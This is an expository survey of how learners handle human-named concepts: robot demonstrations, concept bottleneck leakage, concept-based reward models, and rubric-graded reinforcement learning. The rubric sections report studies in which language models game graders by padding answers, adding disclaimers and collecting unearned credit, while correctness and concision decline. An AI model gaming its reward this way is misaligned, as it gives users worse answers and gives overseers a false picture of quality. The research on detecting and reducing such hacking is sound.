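A feature can be on the robot's list and still be poorly taught. A person who concentrates on keeping a cup upright may pass the laptop at a different distance each time. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, the probability of a demonstration ξ is

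P(ξ) ∝ exp(Σᵢ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(ξ))

Here θᵢ is how much the person values feature i, and βᵢ is how much care they took over it. Only the product of the two affects the demonstrations, so the robot can't tell whether the person didn't value a feature or didn't pay attention to it.

The robot decides which features to ask about by measuring how much each one varies across demonstrations, since people usually keep a feature steady when they pay attention to it. Some features naturally vary more than others, so the robot compares each feature's variance with its variance in simulated demonstrations where the feature did or didn't matter. Before the robot asks anything, a language model removes features that seem irrelevant to the task, such as the distance to an apple. The robot then lists the remaining features it is uncertain about and asks for new demonstrations.

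In the study with twelve people, this explanation raised the quality of the learned reward by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. Quality fell by 0.018 when the robot gave no guidance and by 0.016 when it showed its planned path. The improvement depended on the learner treating the new demonstrations as strong evidence about the named feature and weak evidence about the others. When the learner weighted all features equally, the explained demonstrations lowered quality by 0.017. When it used the uneven weighting in all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. The explanation helped largely because it justified assuming that people were attending to the named feature.

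Merker and colleagues use the same diagnosis to choose comparisons between two movements. Before the robot asks any questions, they change its prior. The new prior keeps what the robot learned from the demonstrations about well-taught features, discards what it seemed to learn about poorly taught ones, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. The robot then chooses the questions it expects to be most informative, which are mainly about the poorly taught features.

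With the new prior and no explanations, the learned reward across 20 simulated cases was on average 13.0% better than with the standard method after five questions and 11.3% better after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in a scene with a stove where the demonstrations had neglected two features. When simulated users received explanations but the robot kept the standard prior, the reward was worse than without explanations in all four settings tested. With real people, the new prior also improved the reward, and explanations helped more when combined with it. Real participants may not have ignored the other features as completely as the simulated users did.

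### Whether explanations press the robot's list on people

Naming the feature a robot lacks changes what people teach it. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, participants reported emphasizing only the neglected feature in 12 of 24 cases after an explanation that named it, and in none without guidance. Their demonstrations also varied more on the features the robot hadn't named, which suggests participants paid less attention to those features. This narrower focus is useful if the robot has already learned the other features, but harmful if it has misjudged one of them.

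A feature that isn't on the list causes a different problem. Suppose a user cares about a sleeping cat, but the robot has no feature for it. The robot asks the user to compare two ways of moving a cup, focusing on its distance from the laptop. One keeps the cup farther from the laptop but passes close to the cat. If the user follows the instruction and chooses it, the robot learns nothing about the cat. If the user chooses the other movement for the cat's sake, the robot takes this as evidence that the user likes the cup near the laptop.

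Neither study could show how often this happens, because the researchers assigned participants objectives that were all on the robot's list. In Merker and colleagues' study, explanations made the purpose of the questions clearer, but participants did not feel significantly better able to express what the robot needed to learn. The study had only twelve participants, so it doesn't rule out a benefit, but it gives no sign that explanations help people say anything beyond an answer to the question.

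Feature traces let the user introduce a concept the designers never considered. But to know when to ask for a trace, the robot needs to observe behavior that its existing features can't explain. People told to consider only a listed feature provide less of that evidence, so a robot that asks such questions should also ask some that let people respond to anything they notice.

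## Recognizing birds through named attributes: concept bottlenecks and reward models

The robot arm could not learn about a laptop until someone taught it a feature for laptops, whereas a network that learns from photographs can use anything in the picture, including things that no labeler would count as evidence. If every robin in the training photographs sits against the sky, the network may learn to recognize robins by the sky. A concept bottleneck is meant to prevent this by requiring the network to first predict a fixed list of concepts that people have named, such as wing color and beak shape, and then choose the species from those predictions alone.

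### Predicting the concepts first

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) applied this older idea to modern neural networks in two tasks. The first was to name a bird's species, using 11,788 photographs of 200 species with 112 yes-or-no attributes. The second was to grade knee arthritis from 0 to 3, using 36,369 X-rays with ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. Radiologists use the same ten concepts to assign the grade.

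To build the bottleneck, Koh and colleagues took an ordinary image network, resized one of its layers to one unit per concept, and trained each unit to match its concept's label. The part of the network before this layer turns an image into concept scores, and the part after it turns the scores into an answer. They compared three ways of training the two parts:

- Independent training. The first part learns to predict concepts from images. The second learns to predict answers from the labelers' own concept labels, and receives the first part's scores only when the model is in use.
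- Sequential training. The first part learns as before, and the second then learns from the first part's scores, mistakes included.
- Joint training. Both parts learn together and minimize a combined loss.

loss = (loss on the answer) + λ · (loss on the concepts)

The constant λ sets how strictly the training enforces the labelers' concepts. At λ = 0, the model is an ordinary network. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), an early critique, acknowledges that results depend heavily on the choice of λ. It used λ = 0.01 for the birds and λ = 1 for the X-rays, the same values as Koh and colleagues.

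| Training | Typical error in X-ray grade | Birds misidentified | Birds misidentified after a change of background |
|---|---|---|---|
| No concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% | 62.7% |
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 48.2% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 49.6% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 48.2% |

On the X-rays, the bottleneck didn't reduce accuracy, and the sequential version needed only about a quarter of the data to match the ordinary network. On the original bird photographs, every bottleneck did worse than the ordinary network. The best result, 16.2% of birds misidentified, came from a network that learned to predict the attributes as a side task but didn't have to base its answer on them. So learning the attribute labels helped the network identify birds, but restricting it to those attributes made it less accurate.

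Koh and colleagues also worked out a simple case in which a bottleneck should learn from fewer examples. Suppose the concepts are a linear function of the input plus some noise, and the answer is a linear function of the concepts plus some noise. As the training data grow, the avoidable error of an independent bottleneck, divided by that of an ordinary model, is at most

((k/d) · σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

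There are k concepts and d input numbers. The noise in the answer has variance σ_Y², and the noise in the concepts has variance σ_C². With 10 concepts, 1,000 input numbers and a tenth as much noise in the concepts as in the answer, the ratio is at most 0.1. The calculation assumes that the answer depends only on the listed concepts.

The bottleneck also lets a person correct the model. If the model mistakes a flaw in an X-ray for a bone spur, a radiologist can change that score, and the model then computes a new grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing scores with the labels in the dataset. Two corrections per X-ray reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Corrections also helped with the birds, though it took several to make a large difference, and the simulation assumed that the birder made no mistakes.

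### Birds on the wrong background

For the last column of the table, Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In training, each species always appeared against the same kind of background, such as a forest path. For the test, they reshuffled the backgrounds, so the same species might appear in a coffee shop. A network that relied on this spurious feature would fail. The bottlenecks' error rate was about 14 percentage points lower than the ordinary network's.

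Koh and colleagues explain this by noting that species share attributes. In training, each species appears on only one kind of background, but many species have black wings, so black wings appear on many backgrounds. The background is therefore a much poorer clue to wing color than to species.

Sharing labels across species would probably not be enough on its own. If someone gave each species 112 random yes-or-no labels, each label would also appear on many backgrounds. But the birds that shared a label would have nothing visible in common, whereas black wings look much the same on a crow and a cormorant. The network could predict a random label only by recognizing each species, or each background, separately. Koh and colleagues didn't test random labels, but they say they would not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust.

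The protection was only partial. The bottlenecks misidentified about half of the birds, roughly twice the error rate on ordinary photographs, and their error rate on the attributes rose from about 3% to 7%. The backgrounds evidently still influenced the concept scores.

The list of attributes was also unusually good. The original labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues gave every bird the majority label of its species. If most crows in the data had black wings, they recorded black wings for all crows. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) confirmed in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* that a classifier given the true values of these 112 attributes identifies the species with 100% accuracy. The test with new backgrounds therefore shows how well human concepts work when the list includes every concept needed for the task.

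### How a missing concept gets through the bottleneck

Suppose a model has to tell crows from ravens, and the only concept on its list is "black wings". Both birds have black wings. They differ in tail shape, which is visible in the photograph but isn't on the list.

A model that used the concept as intended would give both birds a score of, say, 0.99 for black wings. Its species prediction would then be a fifty-fifty guess, with a penalty of −log 0.5, or 0.69. Joint training can find a solution with a lower total penalty. The first part of the network gives crows a score of 0.95 and ravens a score of 0.75, and the second part maps 0.95 to crow and 0.75 to raven. Both scores are above 0.5, so the model still counts as having recognized the black wings every time. Its average penalty on the concept rises from 0.01 to 0.17, while its penalty on the species falls to almost nothing. The total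 is about 0.17λ, compared with 0.69 + 0.01λ for the intended solution, so it is lower whenever λ is below about 4.3.

A higher λ doesn't rule it out. The network can move the scores closer together, for example to 0.999 and 0.99, which adds almost nothing to the concept loss. The second part then needs to be more sensitive to small differences.

Information that isn't in the named concepts still passes through the bottleneck, which is called leakage. Here the model has used the shape of the tail to identify the species, but someone who inspects it sees a correct answer about wing color followed by a correct species, and would naturally think that it had used the labeler's concepts.

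Corrections then stop working. If a birder sees a score of 0.75 for a raven's wings and corrects it to 1, the model changes its answer to "crow", because 1 is closer to the crow's 0.95 than to the raven's 0.75. Koh and colleagues saw a mild version of this in an X-ray model they trained with a low λ of 0.01. Replacing its concept scores with the true values slightly increased its error.

Parisini and colleagues describe a more serious case. A model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as how aggressive the tumor looks under the microscope. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not among the concepts. If the image contains traces of the spread, the model may encode them in the score for the tumor's appearance. A doctor who corrects that score would then unknowingly also change the information about spread that goes into the recommendation.

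Leakage also weakens the protection against spurious features, since a score that can encode the shape of a tail can also encode the background. In the test with new backgrounds, however, the independent bottleneck did as well as the joint one. Its second part was trained on the labelers' labels instead of the scores, so it could not have learned to use information hidden in the scores. The benefit in that experiment must have come from the concepts themselves.

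### Measuring leakage

Accuracy on the concepts doesn't reveal leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on images of colored shapes, and both got every concept and every answer right. When the researchers replaced the models' concept scores with the true values, one model's accuracy didn't change and the other's fell to about 33%.

They propose a measure based on mutual information, which is the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. For each concept, it compares what the model's score ĉ reveals about the answer y with what the true concept c reveals:

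leakage = max(0, [I(ĉ, y) − I(c, y)] / H(y))

I stands for mutual information, and H(y) is the total uncertainty about the answer. If crows and ravens are equally common, H(y) is one bit. The scores 0.95 and 0.75 provide that full bit because they completely distinguish the two birds, while the true wing color provides no information, so the leakage is (1 − 0) / 1 = 1. If the choice were between crows and white swans, the true wing color would be enough to tell them apart, and the leakage would be zero.

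Across eight datasets, this measure correlated at 0.49 to 0.84 with the accuracy that models lost when true values replaced their concept scores. It requires the true concept labels. It is also computed for one concept at a time, so it would not detect a code in which two scores identify the species only in combination.

### Taking concepts off the list

Parisini and colleagues then removed some concepts. For each of five tasks, they first trained a classifier on the true values of the remaining concepts. Classifiers trained on the complete lists had been right at least 99.9% of the time.

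| Task | Concepts kept | Accuracy from their true values |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of three yes-or-no values | 2 of 3 | 78.6% |
| Simple drawn shapes | 3 of 5 | 74.9% |
| Colored solid shapes | 4 of 6 | 65.5% |
| Bird species | 22 of 112 | 83.6% |
| Benign or malignant skin lesions | 10 of 18 | 84.0% |

In the first row, the two remaining values determine the vote if they agree. If they disagree, the vote depends on the missing third value, so the classifier can only guess, and it is right half the time. The values are slightly correlated, so the two agree about 58% of the time. Correct guesses on half of the other 42% add 21%, for an accuracy of about 79%.

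A bottleneck that used only the listed concepts could not do better than these figures. But with a low λ, the models trained on incomplete lists were about as accurate as those trained on complete ones, because the missing information leaked. With a high λ, accuracy fell. Parisini and colleagues tested three values of λ on each of the five tasks and found more leakage with the incomplete list in 14 of the 15 cases.

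Raising λ reduced leakage but never eliminated it, and from a λ of about 10 some models no longer learned the task properly. More leakage remained in models that pass on raw scores instead of probabilities. This may be because, as with the crows and ravens, probabilities of 0.999 and 0.99 are hard to tell apart, while the corresponding raw scores of 6.9 and 4.6 are easy to tell apart. Concept embedding models, a popular variant, represent each concept by a list of numbers instead of just one. Their accuracy on the birds stayed essentially the same when up to 90% of the concepts were missing, so it can't have depended much on the named concepts.

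Parisini and colleagues conclude that a task isn't suited to a concept-based model if the true concepts don't predict the answer well enough and nobody can supply more of them.

### What it costs to prevent leakage

The direct remedy is to penalize a score for containing information about anything except its concept. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) proposes a method that pulls the score for a yes-or-no concept toward 3 when the concept is present and toward −3 when it is absent. Crows and ravens would both end up near 3 on a concept they share. The method also adds random noise to the scores, which masks small differences.

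They tested this after deliberately leaving out some of the relevant concepts. In the table, leakage is the share of the uncertainty about the missing concepts that the scores remove, beyond what the listed concepts reveal. Each cell gives the result for the ordinary bottleneck first, then for the strictest version of the new method.

| Images | Leakage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Objects in varying positions | 28.1% → 0.0% | 99.9% → 24.9% |
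| Colored solid shapes | 18.1% → 0.0% | 100.0% → 30.1% |
| Everyday objects and animals | 18.5% → 17.6% | 73.8% → 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8% → 2.4% | 77.6% → 73.5% |
| Mammals | 1.4% → 0.7% | 91.1% → 88.7% |

The large drop in accuracy in the first row mostly shows how little the listed concepts had to do with the answer. Two other designs that pass along only yes-or-no concepts reached about the same accuracy, 24.2%. Almudévar and colleagues argue that the drop should not count against their method, since the higher accuracy came from information the model wasn't supposed to use.

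Even a little leakage can be enough to keep a model accurate. At the mildest setting, leakage on the colored shapes fell from 18.1% to 2.5%, and the model still got every answer right. At the next setting, leakage fell to 0.2% and accuracy dropped to 32.2%. Ordinary bottlenecks also retained information that was useless for the task, such as the orientation of the colored shapes, so leakage can occur even when it doesn't improve accuracy.

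Another remedy is to pass on only a yes or a no for each concept. "Yes" is the same for a crow and a raven, so the network could signal the difference only by getting some concepts wrong. This restriction usually reduces accuracy somewhat. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) recovers the lost accuracy by modeling which concepts occur together. The model learns typical combinations, such as black wings with a black body, and when someone corrects one concept, it adjusts the probabilities of the others.

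Park's model identified the species correctly 72.4% of the time, compared with 67.3% for an ordinary yes-or-no bottleneck. After five corrections, Park's model reached 96.9% and the ordinary one 76.8%. Park reports that the model doesn't leak. But the list of attributes for these birds is complete, so enough correct answers will always identify the species. If a concept were missing from the list, knowing which concepts go together couldn't replace it.

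### Bottlenecks that work with any words

Labeling concepts by hand is expensive, so many newer bottlenecks use a model trained on images and captions to score how well each concept's name fits an image. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) found that several influential designs of this kind ignore the concepts. They multiply the model's internal description of the image by one matrix to get the concept scores, then multiply the scores by another to get the answer. Two such multiplications are equivalent to one, so the model can learn whatever a classifier without concepts would have learned. Bottlenecks of this type correctly identified over 85% of images from 100 categories even when the "concepts" were random strings of letters or vocabulary from Roman law.

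Tapli and colleagues inserted a nonlinear step before the concept scores, which prevented the two multiplications from merging. Irrelevant concepts then lowered accuracy by about 25 points, to around 60%. Guessing would give 1%, so even irrelevant concepts let a lot of information through.

With relevant concepts, the new design reached 82.3% accuracy, compared with 91.3% for a classifier without a bottleneck. Training the bottleneck model to imitate that classifier raised its accuracy to 85.5%. This training rewards the model for reproducing judgments that may rest on information outside the listed concepts, which is the same pressure that causes leakage. Tapli and colleagues say that leakage in these models still needs investigation.

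Automatic labels also change whose concepts the model learns. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, compared automatic labels with human experts' labels and found that the two can differ considerably, even when experts had written the concept descriptions. Debole and colleagues add that it isn't clear whether leakage should always be avoided, because in some settings it has made models respond better to corrections.

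### A reward model with ten concepts

A reward model can have a bottleneck too. Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, built one that scores a chatbot's answers on ten concepts: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, safety and readability. The reward is a weighted sum of the ten scores, but the weights depend on the question:

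R(question, answer) = w₁(question) · c₁(question, answer) + … + w₁₀(question) · c₁₀(question, answer)

Safety can therefore count for more in a question about medicines than in one about poetry. The list stays the same for every question, unlike a rubric written for each one.

GPT-4o served as the labeler, comparing two answers on each concept, for example by judging which was more coherent. Labeling every pair on all ten concepts would be expensive, so the method selects the labels with the greatest expected information gain, which is how much a label should reduce the reward model's uncertainty.

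The program estimates this gain by comparing the predictions of several plausible versions of the model. Suppose one version gives a 90% probability that answer A is more helpful, and another gives a 90% probability that answer B is. Their average prediction is fifty-fifty, which has one bit of uncertainty, but each version's own prediction has only 0.47 bits. The difference, 0.53 bits, is how much information the label is expected to provide about which version is right. If both versions had predicted fifty-fifty, perhaps because the pair is a close call, the gain would be zero, since a label would not favor either version.

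In tests on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 64,000 questions with four answers each, this rule improved accuracy on the concepts faster than choosing labels at random. Choosing the labels with the most uncertain predictions made no significant difference. The reward model's accuracy on preferences was about the same under each rule.

That last result is odd, because Laguna and colleagues had computed the preferences as a weighted sum of GPT-4o's ten concept judgments. Better predictions of the concepts should have led to better predictions of the preferences. They suspect noisy or biased feedback. Leakage is another possible explanation, since the reward model trains on the preferences as well as the concepts, and its concept scores could encode the preferences without measuring the concepts they are named for. Laguna and colleagues mention this risk but didn't measure it.

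Computing the preferences this way also means that no concept could be missing. The experiment didn't include a distribution shift either, because the test questions came from the same dataset as the training questions. Like the mushroom study in which participants were told what to prefer, it tested whether the learner could recover a formula written in the labeler's terms. It leaves open whether those ten terms cover what people want from an answer.

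### Predicting votes on Reddit

*PrefPalette* (Li, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) used votes from the discussion site Reddit rather than preferences constructed from a list. Its model uses 19 attributes to predict which of two comments got more net votes from its community. Nine describe style, such as formality, humor, sarcasm and verbosity. The other ten are basic values from the work of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as tradition, security and achievement.

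A large language model rewrote comments into versions meant to differ only in one attribute, such as formality. Small models then learned to tell which version had more of that attribute. The preference model combines the small models' internal representations of a comment, weighting them according to the context.

PrefPalette's preference model reads the comment directly as well as its attributes, so it isn't a true bottleneck. Training drops the attributes more and more often, and the finished model works without them. It may have retained what it learned from them, but no one can correct its answer by changing an attribute.

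The model predicted 84.9% of preferences correctly, averaged over 45 communities. Li and colleagues emphasize that this is 46.6% better than GPT-4o's 57.9%, but GPT-4o was not trained on the votes. The same kind of model trained without attributes reached 83.7%, so the attributes added 1.2 percentage points.

Li and colleagues trained this system on comments from 2022 and also tested it under a distribution shift, on comments from January 2023.

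| Model | Same period as training | January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 80.9% | 56.2% |
| Text and time of posting | 83.7% | 68.0% |
| The same, with attribute scores added to the text | 84.0% | 68.0% |
| PrefPalette | 84.9% | 69.3% |

Every model got much worse after the shift. PrefPalette's lead over the model with text and time was 1.2 points before the shift and 1.3 points after it, so the table gives little support for Li and colleagues' conclusion that the attributes make the model more robust to changes over time. The large difference is between the model that was given the time a comment was posted and the one that wasn't.

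They also left out whole groups of attributes. Without the nine style attributes, average accuracy fell from 84.9% to 84.4%. In a community devoted to humor, where style matters most, it fell from 91.4% to 88.6%. These losses are small partly because the model can still recognize a joke from the text. Li and colleagues did not report how the models with missing attributes performed on the later comments, so their study also leaves the effect of a missing concept under distribution shift untested.

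Li and colleagues acknowledge that some preferences depend on things outside the 19 attributes, such as factual correctness, and that the model could rely on spurious correlations. This may have happened with AskHistorians, a community where people answer questions about history. The model gave the most weight to verbosity, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that the community values thorough answers. They may be right, but if members vote for correct answers and those tend to be long, the model could be using verbosity as a proxy for correctness. The votes would look the same in either case unless some long answers were wrong.

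## Medical answers graded by rubric: optimizing a list of criteria

With rubrics, developers can write new criteria for each question instead of applying the same ten concepts to all of them. For a question about a baby's fever, the criteria might be that the answer explains when to go to a hospital, gives a temperature and mentions fluids. Shan and Shao (2026) explain in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that rubrics are appealing because people can read why an answer scored well and choose which qualities earn reward. Rubrics also make reinforcement learning possible for questions that have no single correct answer for a program to check.

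### How a rubric becomes a reward

Each criterion has a weight w. Another language model, the grader, reads an answer and decides for each criterion whether the answer meets it (g = 1) or not (g = 0). The reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

R = (w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Some rubrics also give negative weights to faults, and an answer earns those points by avoiding the faults. The model in training receives only the question. It writes several answers, often 16, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

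Suppose a rubric has three criteria with weights 5, 3 and 2. A padded answer meets all three and scores 10/10 = 1.0, even though it also makes a false claim that no criterion covers. A short, correct answer meets the first two and scores 8/10 = 0.8. If these are the only two answers in the group, the average score is 0.9, so training favors the answer with the false claim.

The labeler could add a criterion that the answer contains no false claims. With a weight of 3, the padded answer would score 10/13 = 0.77 and the short one 11/13 = 0.85. Any weight above 2 reverses the order here, because the padding earned 2 points. Padding can earn more points on a rubric with thirty criteria, so the new criterion would need a larger weight. The criterion is also all or nothing, so an answer that already contains one false claim loses no more points for a second.

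### When the grader misapplies the rubric

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied how models exploit this kind of reward. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 12,519 medical questions and separately on 19,806 science questions. They kept another 1,391 medical and 2,201 science questions for testing. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a dataset whose criteria were written by language models, so the labeler was also a model.

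Each field had two training runs, one with GPT-4o-mini as a cheap, weak grader and one with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, also graded answers but took no part in the training. On the original model's answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on about 83% of the medical criteria and 76% of the science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with it on about 92% in both fields.

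A grader can give credit that the rubric doesn't justify, and the model can learn to produce answers that get it. Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the grader had started counting as met. With the weak grader, the share of these that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Often the grader gave credit for a criterion with several parts when the answer covered only some of them.

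*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) tested two graders more directly. They took 1,000 answers and deleted everything in each that satisfied a particular criterion. GPT-4o-mini still credited 82% of the criteria it had credited before, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini still credited 70%.

Better graders reduce this problem, but even a perfect grader would give the padded answer in the example a score of 1.0, because the rubric doesn't mention the false claim.

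### When the rubric leaves something out

To look for such gaps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical model trained with the strong grader and compared its answers to 500 questions with the original model's. When the panel judged by the rubric, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions. When the same three judges had no rubric, they preferred the original on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

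| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Concision | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained model improved only in completeness, and its answers were nearly three times as long. In science, with the strong grader, the overall rating fell by only 0.31 points, but the original model still won most comparisons.

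Mahmoud and colleagues point to an imbalance in the criteria. They had a language model classify 12,956 of them. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a certain format, carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that require it to be free of something, such as errors or invented details, carried 8.6%. This imbalance is hard to avoid because a labeler can list the facts an answer should mention but not every way it could mislead or ramble.

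During training, the weighted share of criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for content the answer should contain, but fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%, for content it should avoid. The share rose most for safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a doctor, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

The model couldn't see the rubrics during training, and a disclaimer is a good guess at what the rubric for almost any medical question contains. Not seeing the rubric seems to have been the main difficulty. When Mahmoud and colleagues put it in the original model's instructions, the panel scored the model's answers at about 0.75 before any training. That is about twice the best score the model reached in training with the weak grader.

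This account of the cause rests on correlations. Across training, answers to a given question that met more of the content criteria tended to be longer and to contain more false claims, but the proportion of claims that were false hardly changed. The model seems to have made more errors mainly because it made more claims. The judges scored correctness by counting errors and gave the lowest score to any answer with five or more, so a long answer could lose points even if its individual sentences were no less reliable.

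The decline was also smaller on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, where the overall rating fell from 4.64 to 4.41. A likely reason is that the model's answers grew only two thirds longer on these questions. Mahmoud and colleagues note that HealthBench's rubrics give more weight, 22.5%, to avoiding things, but that can't explain the smaller fall, because the model had trained on the other rubrics and the judges saw none.

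The judges were models too, and Mahmoud and colleagues trained only once in each setup. They compared the panel with medical and science experts only on whether answers met individual criteria, not on which whole answer was better. The judges without a rubric also worked from a list of criteria, the five specific qualities in the table, and were instructed to rate a short, accurate answer above a longer one with several errors. The experiment therefore compares specific criteria with general ones, which include the faults that the rubrics mostly leave out.

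### Changing the reward to test the explanation

*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence about the cause because it measures how changing the reward affects the answers. The researchers trained the same original model on the same medical questions, separately with each of several rewards. GPT-5.4 then compared each trained model with the original, without a rubric.

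| Reward | Wins against the original | Criteria met, by weight | Length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard weighted sum | 3.1% | 35.7% | 9,195 |
| Two general criteria added | 4.3% | 37.6% | 8,457 |
| More weight on avoiding things | 8.5% | 36.4% | 9,106 |
| New criteria added during training | 10.6% | 38.7% | 8,736 |
| Preference between whole answers | 65.4% | 27.5% | 3,584 |
| Weighted sum combined with precision | 68.0% | 32.5% | 3,533 |

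The two general criteria required every part of the answer to be necessary and every claim to be correct. Adding these criteria made almost no difference, even though they covered the qualities that had declined. A likely reason, as in the example, is that each is a single yes-or-no item in a long list, so an answer that has already failed it can add more padding without losing more points.

Precision charges for every sentence instead. The grader splits the answer into sentences and counts those that are both correct and necessary. The reward combines the share of such sentences, P, with the ordinary rubric score, R, in a harmonic mean:

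reward = 2PR / (P + R)

If three of the eight sentences in the example's padded answer are correct and necessary, P is 0.375 and the reward is 0.55. If the short answer has two sentences and both are correct and necessary, its reward is 0.89, so training would now favor it.

This method gives the labeler's list even more influence, because a sentence counts as necessary only if it helps to meet a listed criterion. Suppose the short answer adds a correct and useful warning that the labeler forgot to list. The warning wouldn't change the standard reward, but it would lower the new one from 0.89 to 0.73. In the experiment, this did no obvious harm on average, and the judge rated the resulting model higher than the original on completeness and safety.

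The feedback in the fifth row of results is close to outcome feedback. The grader compared each new answer as a whole with the original model's answer, although it was instructed to consider the rubric, necessity and correctness. The resulting model won almost as often as the one trained with precision, but met fewer of the criteria.

All these win rates depend heavily on the judge's instructions. When Ryu and colleagues repeated some comparisons with the same judge but different instructions, one model trained with a variant of their reward won 88.6% of the time instead of 20.7%. They didn't report the standard reward's result under the new instructions, so the 3.1% in the table may partly reflect the original instructions.

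*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* supports the medical result with other judges. Without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model's medical answers in 66% of pairs, and GPT-5.6-luna in 94%. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was not to bury the referral in a long text. In science, however, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 1% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 90%, a difference so large that any conclusion from a single judge is doubtful.

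The same researchers also tested the reward without training anything. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured the change in reward:

- Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points.
- Deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9 points.
- Recommending an unnecessary, high-risk test raised it by 0.3 points.

Just rewording an answer changed the reward by about one point, so the last two edits had no clear effect. No criterion forbade needless tests. After the researchers grouped the criteria and added a sentence to each group describing what would make an answer fail, the same recommendation of needless tests lowered the reward by 5.8 points. This is direct evidence that omitting a criterion removes the incentive to avoid the fault it would have covered.

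But omissions are only part of the cause, since grouping the existing criteria had already recovered about a third of the loss on the physicians' criteria. Shortening the trained model's answers by 42% recovered only about one of the 28 points lost, so length alone was not responsible either. Grouping and failure sentences together recovered about 11 points, less than half of the loss.

### Where training on rubrics helps

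Outside medicine, training on rubrics has produced large gains. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the standard weighted sum gave these results for a model with four billion parameters:

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Writing tasks (WritingBench) | 49.2 | 64.6 |
| Creative writing | 27.9 | 35.0 |
| Difficult chat requests | 12.9 | 17.3 |
| Research questions | 51.8 | 62.9 |
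| Science exam (GPQA-Diamond) | 41.1 | 44.7 |
| Medical exam (MedQA) | 65.2 | 62.6 |

The exams don't use rubrics, so the gain in science can't come from satisfying a grader. On writing tasks, judges without a rubric preferred the trained model in nearly every pair. The researchers don't know why the problem didn't appear in writing. They suggest that a writing model may work new material into the text instead of appending it. In their edits, naming an item without discussing it also earned almost no credit under the writing rubrics.

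Training the same model to imitate example answers from the rubric dataset produced some of these gains without optimizing a list. Its average across the tests was 45.0, compared with 45.6 for training on rubrics, and its score on the physicians' medical criteria rose from 54.1 to 66.3. But imitation lowered the science exam score by 5 points for this model and 12 for a larger one, while training on rubrics raised it for both.

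### Revising the criteria during training

Fan and Yoon's method, MetaRubric, changes the rubric as the model learns. After each stage of training, the program gives more weight to the types of criteria that the model misses most often. A language model also rewords unclear criteria. For example, "considers the patient's location" might become "asks for the patient's location", so that an answer no longer gets credit for remarking that guidelines vary by region. The program accepts a revision only if it brings the grading closer to a stronger panel's and keeps the original requirement.

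During training on HealthBench, MetaRubric revised 45.2% of the 10,448 criteria. On the benchmark's hardest questions, a small model's accuracy score was 8.8 before training, 10.6 after training with a fixed rubric and 13.0 after training with MetaRubric. Training a model from the start on the final, revised rubric gave only 9.0. Fan and Yoon suggest that the criteria have to match the errors a model is making at the time, though they ran each setup only once.

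These revisions clarify the labeler's criteria and change how strongly training optimizes for them, but they can't add a requirement the labeler forgot. MetaRubric handles some omissions separately, by capping the reward according to how well the evidence supports the answer's claims and lowering it for irrelevance, incoherence or padding. The designers chose these concepts before training, and the revisions don't add to them.

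One method in Ryu and colleagues' comparison extends the vocabulary by adding new criteria during training, based on differences between the current model's answers and the original model's. It raised the win rate only from 3.1% to 10.6%. Shan and Shao warn that criteria that change with the model can drift away from their original purpose. Fan and Yoon's rule against new requirements prevents some of this drift, but it also leaves the omissions in place.

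### Dropping criteria at random

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) remove a random selection of the criteria, usually 30% to 50%, at each training step and leave the rest unchanged. They grade all answers to a question on the same remaining criteria. A trick that satisfies only one criterion, such as opening every answer with a tidy summary to look "well-organized", then earns a reward less often.

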